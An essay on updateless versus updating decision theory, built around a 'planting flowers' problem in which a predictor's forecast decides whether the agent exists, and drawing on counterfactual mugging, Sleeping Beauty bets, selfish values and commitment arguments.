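In the worked case, the agent never has a chance to commit before the forecast. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* considers an agent that follows some updating theory X and, at the earliest opportunity, commits itself to the policies that look best by its current beliefs. The essay calls the result "Son of X". If commitment is the agent's only reason to follow such policies, it has no reason yet to pay when it is "born into" counterfactual mugging, meaning that Omega approached it before it made any commitment.

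What Son of X does also depends on X. Suppose Omega made its prediction before the agent committed, but asks for the money afterwards. Son of causal decision theory refuses, because the commitment came too late to affect the prediction. An evidential agent may commit to paying, because it doesn't yet know how the coin will land and committing is evidence that Omega predicted it would pay.

Cooper and colleagues mention a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor studies the agent's DNA at birth. After that, a causal theorist recommends taking both boxes, however early the agent deliberates. In the planting-flowers problem, the predictor makes its forecast even earlier. Nothing the agent does in its life can causally affect that forecast, so an agent following Son of causal decision theory leaves the bed empty.

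Son of evidential decision theory does no better here, although it might have paid Omega. In that case, it could commit to paying before it learned how the coin landed. But any agent making a commitment already knows that it exists, so its decision to plant can't be good news about whether it exists.

Who benefits also matters. *Two Types of Updatelessness* calls a case "all-upside" when the agent that decides is the one that gains. In "mixed-upside" cases, such as counterfactual mugging, the gain goes to other possible selves that the deciding agent no longer believes in. Whether the policy is better in these cases depends entirely on one's prior.

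The flower bed fits neither description neatly. Out of every 100 possible planters, 90 exist, and at least 40 of those wouldn't exist if they were non-planters. So some of the gain goes to agents that actually plant, whereas an agent that pays Omega never receives any of the 10,000 dollars. But a planter has already received its gain before it plants, like the traveller in Parfit's Hitchhiker who has reached town.

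### A coin tossed before anyone was born

Fallenstein has held both positions. In an April 2010 post, Fallenstein argued that self-modification was the correct justification for updateless decision theory, and accepted what follows if it is the only justification. In one example, Omega tossed its coin a million years ago and would have turned the sky green if the coin had landed the other way. It now asks for the money. Everyone has always seen a blue sky, and so has always had enough information to know that paying gains nothing. Nobody ever had an incentive to become someone who pays, so on this view nobody should pay.

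By the same reasoning, the agent at the flower bed should keep its 10, because it has known that it exists for as long as it has known anything.

By February 2014 Fallenstein had changed position, partly because of l-zombies, possible minds that never physically run. If the coin had landed the other way, the people who grow up under a blue sky would have been l-zombies. Omega could still have worked out what they would do and acted on it. If they reason that the sky is blue and that they can only lose by paying, Omega predicts a refusal and the green-sky world doesn't get the reward. The real people reason as the l-zombies do, so they should pay. Fallenstein's other reason was that every way of making the 2010 view precise had run into trouble in problems where agents can influence whether they exist, such as the button problem.

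Fallenstein didn't think that people should doubt their own existence. If everyone who seems to have experiences concludes that they exist, the l-zombies are wrong, but nobody experiences their thoughts, so everyone who actually experiences reaching this conclusion is right. In ordinary life it doesn't matter what l-zombies conclude either, because what they would do affects nothing unless something like Omega responds to their decisions.

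A person's choice can therefore conflict with their beliefs and feelings. In the version of counterfactual mugging where Omega will either create a benevolent AI or destroy the world, Fallenstein advises someone who learns that the unlikely heads came up to give the answer that dooms the world, and to be deeply sad about it. Under the prior, that answer was almost certain to save humanity. But if the person were cheerful for that reason, the only cheerful person in existence would be one whose world is about to end. A planter is in a more comfortable position, because it can be certain that it exists, be glad of it, and still plant the flowers.

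There may not be any l-zombies. Fallenstein thought the universe is probably large enough to contain every physically possible human brain, and *SUDT* maintains that the argument for updateless choice still works in that case.

A more serious difficulty is that the argument may not give a selfish agent a reason to plant. It shows that the predictor treats a whole class of reasoners alike and that, at b = 0, the class does better if its members plant. An agent that already exists and cares only about its own life can accept both points and still ask why it should care how the class does. Paul Christiano, who also opposes updating, suspects that the problem is the word "exist". He asks in what sense a copy does not exist if what happens in the world depends on its decision. But a predicted agent can exist in this sense, as something the predictor reasons about, without ever having a life worth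 9 or 10.

The difference between choosing and hoping came up earlier in an exchange about the Great Filter, the hypothetical obstacle that stops nearly all life from spreading through space. In *Late Great Filter Is Not Bad News*, Dai imagines someone choosing between destroying the Earth now and having it destroyed a million years ago. Destroying it now is better, since humanity at least gets its history. Dai inferred that learning the filter lies in our future isn't bad news. Fallenstein came to agree about the choice but still denied that anyone should be happy about the news. A commenter under Dai's post found commitments that one might have wanted to make before the universe began "not very relevant" to what counts as bad news today. Likewise, the agent deciding whether to plant flowers doesn't have to settle which policy the well-wisher in the table should hope for.

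### Selfish agents

In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai asks how anyone could build a selfish agent and gives three possible designs. The agent could value its own perceptions. It could have a fixed utility function that contains a detailed description of the agent. Or it could start out caring about everyone and, with each observation, stop caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

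Agents that value their perceptions and agents whose circle of concern shrinks both refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, and both would want to change themselves if they thought ahead. In Dai's simplest illustration, an egoist is about to be copied, and one of the copies will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist hopes the chooser will give the other copy the 2 units. Afterwards, the chooser takes the 1 unit for itself. A fixed self-description would avoid this conflict, but humans aren't born with descriptions of themselves in their brains.

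An agent that discovers this conflict in itself could *freeze* its values, committing to the selfish values it has now. Or it could decide that its observations should never have changed what it cares about, and *rewind* its values to an earlier point. If that point is before its first observation, it is no longer selfish at all.

The two remedies give different answers in the flower problem. An agent that freezes its values already exists when it does so, and it has no reason to start caring about possibilities in which it never exists, so it leaves the bed empty. An agent that rewinds completely cares about everyone, so its own 10 or 9 is one item in a larger sum. Whether it plants depends on what the world would be like without it, as it did for the altruists with a friend.

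A commenter replied to Dai that a selfish agent doesn't need a description of itself, because it can use a pointer. A number that gives the position of data on a computer's disk refers to the right data as long as the number stays on that computer, and a brain can refer to "this person" in the same way. This may well explain human selfishness. But in a world without the agent, the pointer refers to nothing, so the agent still has to decide how much to value that world.

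Dai also suggested caring less about possibilities one isn't in, as the agent with the 90% weight did in the button problem. If Omega's prize were 101 dollars instead of 10,000, a fully updateless agent would still pay the 100 dollars, because an even chance of winning 101 dollars or paying 100 has an expected gain of 50 cents. An agent that gave the other possibility less than about 99% weight would refuse.

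In the flower-bed case, a discount of this kind can push the agent the other way. Suppose b = 8 and the agent gives the outcome in which it doesn't exist 90% of its full weight. Planting is then worth 8.82 and leaving the bed empty 8.6, so the agent plants, although with full weight it wouldn't. The discount moves the value of nonexistence towards zero, which lowers it here because that value is positive.

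Dai's other suggestion was a utility function in two parts, with an updateless part for other people and a selfish part that changes as the agent makes observations. Nobody else benefits from the flowers in the worked case, so the first part doesn't affect the choice. The selfish part now concerns only the life the agent is living, so the agent leaves the bed empty at b = 0 as well as at b = 8. "Partial concern" is therefore too vague to settle whether the agent should plant.

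One can also defend planting without appealing to commitment. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* lists an intrinsic preference about what happens in counterfactual worlds as a separate motive for updateless behaviour. An agent with this preference cares at the flower bed about how things would have gone for it in general, much as a person may care about events after their death. It can plant at b = 0 because it wants to, but an agent without the preference can't acquire it from the calculation.

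### The case for updating

The best-developed defence of updating is *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, which concerns an evidential agent that updates on its own existence. Opponents say such an agent will accept bets that together guarantee a loss.

In their example, scientists toss a fair coin on Sunday and put Sleeping Beauty to sleep. On heads they wake her once, and on tails they wake her twice, the second time with no memory of the first. On Sunday she can take a bet that wins about 15 dollars on heads and loses about 15 on tails. Each time she wakes, she can take another that loses about 20 on heads and wins about 5 on tails. Both bets include a tiny margin in her favour. One common rule for updating makes tails twice as likely as heads when she wakes. She also knows that she will answer the same way on both awakenings, so on tails the second bet wins 10 in total. Her expected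 gain, two-thirds of 10, equals her expected loss, one-third of 20, so the margin makes the bet worth taking. She therefore takes both bets and loses about 5 dollars however the coin lands.

The defence depends on what Beauty can do and when. If she can commit herself on Sunday, her theory recommends not taking both bets, and she avoids the loss. If she can't, each decision is the best one available when she makes it. The guaranteed loss appears only from a viewpoint outside both decisions. In the defence, this is compared to a principle that Brian Hedden calls *time-slice rationality*. Several people can each act rationally and still produce a result that is bad for all of them, and on this principle the same is true of a person's earlier and later selves. The defence extends this to counterfactual mugging, where an agent that can commit to paying should do so, but an agent born into the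 problem shouldn't pay.

The agent at the flower bed is a very clear example of an agent born into its problem. It never stood to lose 3.1 by being a non-planter.

In a second argument in the defence, the author finds it bizarrely ad hoc to let one's beliefs about the world depend on one's decision theory or on how much one cares about one's copies. If updating leads to bad bets under evidential decision theory but not under causal decision theory, one might give up updating only to the extent that one accepts the evidential theory. The bad results also depend on how much an agent cares about its copies, so selfish people could update more than altruists.

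Christiano's objection is that an evidential agent that updates counts its evidence twice. His example involves a mathematical claim with a prior probability of 50%, a calculator that is right 99% of the time, and a bet that wins 1 dollar if the claim is true and loses 1,000 if it is false. Suppose that 100 copies of the agent each have such a calculator, and that it cares equally about all of them. If the claim is true, 99 copies see the calculator confirm it. If the claim is false, only 1 does. An agent that sees a confirmation updates to 99% and then multiplies by the number of copies that will bet as it does:

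$$0.99 \times 99 - 0.01 \times 1000 \approx 88.$$

The bet looks excellent. Evaluated from the prior, it is terrible:

$$0.5 \times 99 - 0.5 \times 1000 = -450.5.$$

The first sum includes the calculator's reliability twice, once as a probability and once in the number of copies. Christiano concludes that an evidential agent should use its prior in the calculation without updating it, because counting the copies already has the same effect as updating.

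Much of this argument's force comes from the copies, but in the worked case there is never more than one agent. If that agent updates and compares 10 with 9, it counts nothing twice, but it ignores how its policy affects its chance of existing. Christiano's rule would take that effect into account and have the agent plant at b = 0. But he treats cases of this kind as a question about values. He thinks that once two copies have seen different things, a selfish one may or may not care what happens to the other, and he finds it unclear whether selfish agents should be updateless. So the opponent and the defender of updating are closer on the agent in the worked case than their general positions suggest.

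Dai raised another doubt in the discussion under the defence. Agents that think ahead will eventually commit themselves to stop updating, and their descendants will inherit the commitment. Almost no agent that ever lives will then update, which would be odd if updating were correct. The author answered that those agents were bound by their predecessors, and that someone without such a predecessor is in a different position.

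Dai objected that a person who resolves today to go by today's prior could equally say that they would have made the same resolution at fifteen if they had known about updateless decision theory. They could say it was only an accident that they hadn't, and correct the accident by acting as if they had. The author replied that there is a mistake to correct only from the viewpoint of a hypothetical predecessor, not from that of the person now deciding. Dai's argument is harder to make in the planting-flowers problem, because the agent had no younger self before the forecast, so one would have to be imagined.

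### Acts, policies and past selves

One could try to reconcile the two sides by saying that one is right about acts and the other about policies. William MacAskill has said something similar about the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. He holds that defecting can be the right act even though a cooperator is the right sort of person to be. By analogy, leaving the bed empty is the right act at b = 0, even though a planter is the right sort of agent to be.

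This matches the table and makes each intuition right about something. Abram Demski argues against it in *Coherent Care*. If a decision theory is a design for an agent, we test it by how well the agent does on average in a problem, and at b = 0 agents designed to leave the bed empty do worse. He also holds that an agent is a collection of decisions that share a purpose, and that good advice shouldn't set some of those decisions against others. Telling an agent to commit to planting and later telling it not to plant does this.

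A defender of updating can reject the test, since whether to average over agents that never exist is what's in dispute. The point about shared purpose applies less strongly to the worked case than to most problems, because the agent there makes only one decision and so has no earlier decision to frustrate. Demski also suggests, without claiming to have worked out the details, that an agent that wants utility in the real world rather than some other world could treat how a coin really landed as part of what it cares about. It could then refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging without being inconsistent. An agent that cares only about how things go if it exists could decline to plant on the same grounds.

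A recent attempt to make updateless choices more palatable recommends a single commitment to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to have committed to. It drops the claim that these choices are rational as individual acts. Someone who has made the commitment pays the driver in Parfit's Hitchhiker out of loyalty to their past self. People do something like this when they decide at night to get up early and then, though they don't feel like it, get up because they decided to.

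The test case is an adaptation of MacAskill's "Bomb". The agent must take one of two transparent boxes. The right one holds a glitter bomb that will take hours to clean up. Omega put a real bomb in the left one only if it predicted that the agent, on seeing the bomb there, would take the right one. Omega errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and the agent sees the bomb. Judged in advance, a policy of taking the left box almost certainly avoids the cleaning, with a minute risk of burning to death. So an agent that has made the commitment takes the left box and burns to death. On this account, that choice remains counterintuitive, but loyalty makes it at least conceivable that a real person would make it.

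The agent at the flower bed has no past self from before the forecast to be loyal to. The account sets aside the worry about predictions made before the commitment because nobody has been predicting people in enough detail for it to matter, but in this problem somebody has been predicting the agent in that much detail. The agent might still make the commitment on its first day of life and find that the wording covers planting. If its design made that likely, the predictor will have counted it as a planter. But that prediction would be due to the design, so the agent's reason for keeping its word can't be that giving it improved its chances.

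### A causal agent that may be the forecast

Cooper and colleagues try to derive the policy that would be best to choose in advance while considering only what the agent can cause. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that thinks it has a 50% chance of being the predictor's simulation expects $499,500 more from taking one box, because if it is the simulation, its choice determines what goes into that box.

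The paper extends this to problems where other parts of the world depend on the agent's policy in more complicated ways. Suppose each dependence is differentiable, meaning roughly that it has no jumps or corners. Then we can assign the agent beliefs about who it might be so that the policies causal decision theory allows include the one that is best in advance.

The flower bed makes a tidy example, with a model constructed to fit it. Let the predictor create the agent regardless with probability 0.5, and never create it with probability 0.1. In the remaining 0.4 it runs a simulation and creates the agent if the simulated one plants. An agent that plants with probability p then exists with probability 0.5 + 0.4p, as before. Suppose that the simulated agent cares about the real one's life as its own, and that an agent at a flower bed divides its belief in proportion to the expected number of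 simulated and real agents. These are 0.4 and 0.5 + 0.4p. If it is simulated, planting brings a life worth 10 − p into existence in place of nonexistence. If it is real, planting costs 1. It should plant when

$$0.4\,(10 - p - b) > 0.5 + 0.4p.$$

With b = 0 this holds for every p, so the causal agent plants. A habitual planter would think it about 31% likely that it was the simulation, which is high enough to justify planting when a life worth 9 depends on it. With b = 8 the two sides are equal at p = 0.375, the same mixture that maximised expected utility in advance.

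So a causal agent can reach the updateless answer without deferring to an imaginary earlier self, but it has to believe that it may not be real. That belief seems false in the worked case, where the predictor runs no simulation. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent should perhaps identify with the prediction anyway, because which things an agent identifies with ought to depend only on how they behave. The agent would then have to accept that it might be a forecast written on a piece of paper. They also show that the method has limits when the prediction depends discontinuously on the agent's policy, as it does when a predictor treats every agent with p above 0.5 as a planter. In some problems with such a discontinuity, no reasonable beliefs about who one is will always make causal theory compatible with the policy that is best in advance.

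### Which earlier self to obey

Even an agent with a long past has to decide which of its earlier selves to obey, and when to leave a decision to a later one. Diffractor begins with a reason for waiting. Suppose one of two actions is worth 10 and the other nothing, and the agent will find out tomorrow which is which. Choosing today is worth 5 on average, and choosing tomorrow is worth 10. In general, if v(A) is the value that the agent's later self will put on action A, then

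$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_A v(A)\big] \;\ge\; \max_A \mathbb{E}\big[v(A)\big].$$

Waiting is therefore at least as good as deciding now, as long as the agent doesn't expect its later self to misjudge the actions and would gain nothing just from having decided early. In Diffractor's example of such a gain, an opponent can see commitments the agent makes now but isn't clever enough to work out what the agent will do later.

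The agent should use its current beliefs for future effects. For effects on other branches, or on whether it would get into its present situation at all, it should use the beliefs of an earlier self. Diffractor picks the most recent self that could still make a commitment and hadn't yet seen how things turned out. A later self would consider the matter closed, and an earlier one would think it too soon to decide and leave the decision to someone better informed. Selves in other branches could never bind the agent in this one.

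If the agent exists either way and might only miss the garden, the rule selects the agent just before the forecast, who says to plant at b = 0. If the agent might never have been created, the rule selects no one, because every earlier self has already seen the outcome. One could use a stand-in, an imaginary agent that has the real one's values and doesn't know whether it exists, and UDT in effect does this when it uses the prior. But Diffractor trusted an earlier self because it really could have made the commitment, which a stand-in couldn't have done.

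The rule is also flexible in a way that UDT isn't. An agent that made a promise with a life at stake can break it if it finds that the world is at stake, because surprisingly large effects in the present can outweigh the earlier self's wishes.

Martín Soto's criticism of updatelessness starts from the same trade-off. Letting its actions depend on new information helps an agent respond well in some situations but lets others exploit it in different ones. The best amount of dependence varies with the agent's beliefs, and an updateless agent has to choose it from its prior, before it learns what the others are like. Agents with different priors will choose differently, and may lock themselves into policies that are bad for all of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that updateless agents do learn. They respond to each piece of information as their past selves would have wanted, so information can't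 hurt them. Soto agreed, but said that the difficulty remains because it matters which past self's beliefs the agent is stuck with. The planting-flowers problem has one agent and a predictor with a fixed rule, so miscoordination can't arise, but an agent that started with a wrong belief about the predictor could still be stuck with that belief.

### Where the intuitions come from

Nobody seems to have surveyed people about this problem or run an experiment on it. The only evidence about intuitions comes from authors who report their own, and sometimes what they expect others to say. One writer on counterfactual mugging expects most people to pay, because an even chance of $10,000 for $100 is an amazing deal. Others are just as confident that the updateless answer to Bomb is wrong, and Schwarz has called it insane. Most people who write about these cases have already chosen a theory, and Fallenstein's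 reversal shows that the intuitions they report can change when their theory does.

The size of the sacrifice probably matters. Fallenstein put the fate of the world into counterfactual mugging partly because of a suspicion that people think differently when only dollars are at stake. In another discussion, someone proposed a version in which Omega cuts off the agent's hand instead of taking money, in return for saving the agent's life had the coin landed the other way, and thought it would be very tempting to keep the hand. A loss of 1 out of 10 is small enough that planting seems merely pointless. But with a perfect predictor and b = 0, UDT would have the agent give up 9.9 of its 10, and someone content with the updateless answer in the worked case might not accept a loss that large.

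Wording may also affect these intuitions. One commenter on the button problem recommended stating thought experiments in terms of gains, since people choosing between two bad outcomes may feel guilty, or feel bound to avoid one of them no matter what. Nonexistence invites such reactions because it is easily confused with dying. A reader who feels strongly that the agent should plant could replace the agent with a stranger who might never be born, and see how much of the feeling remains.
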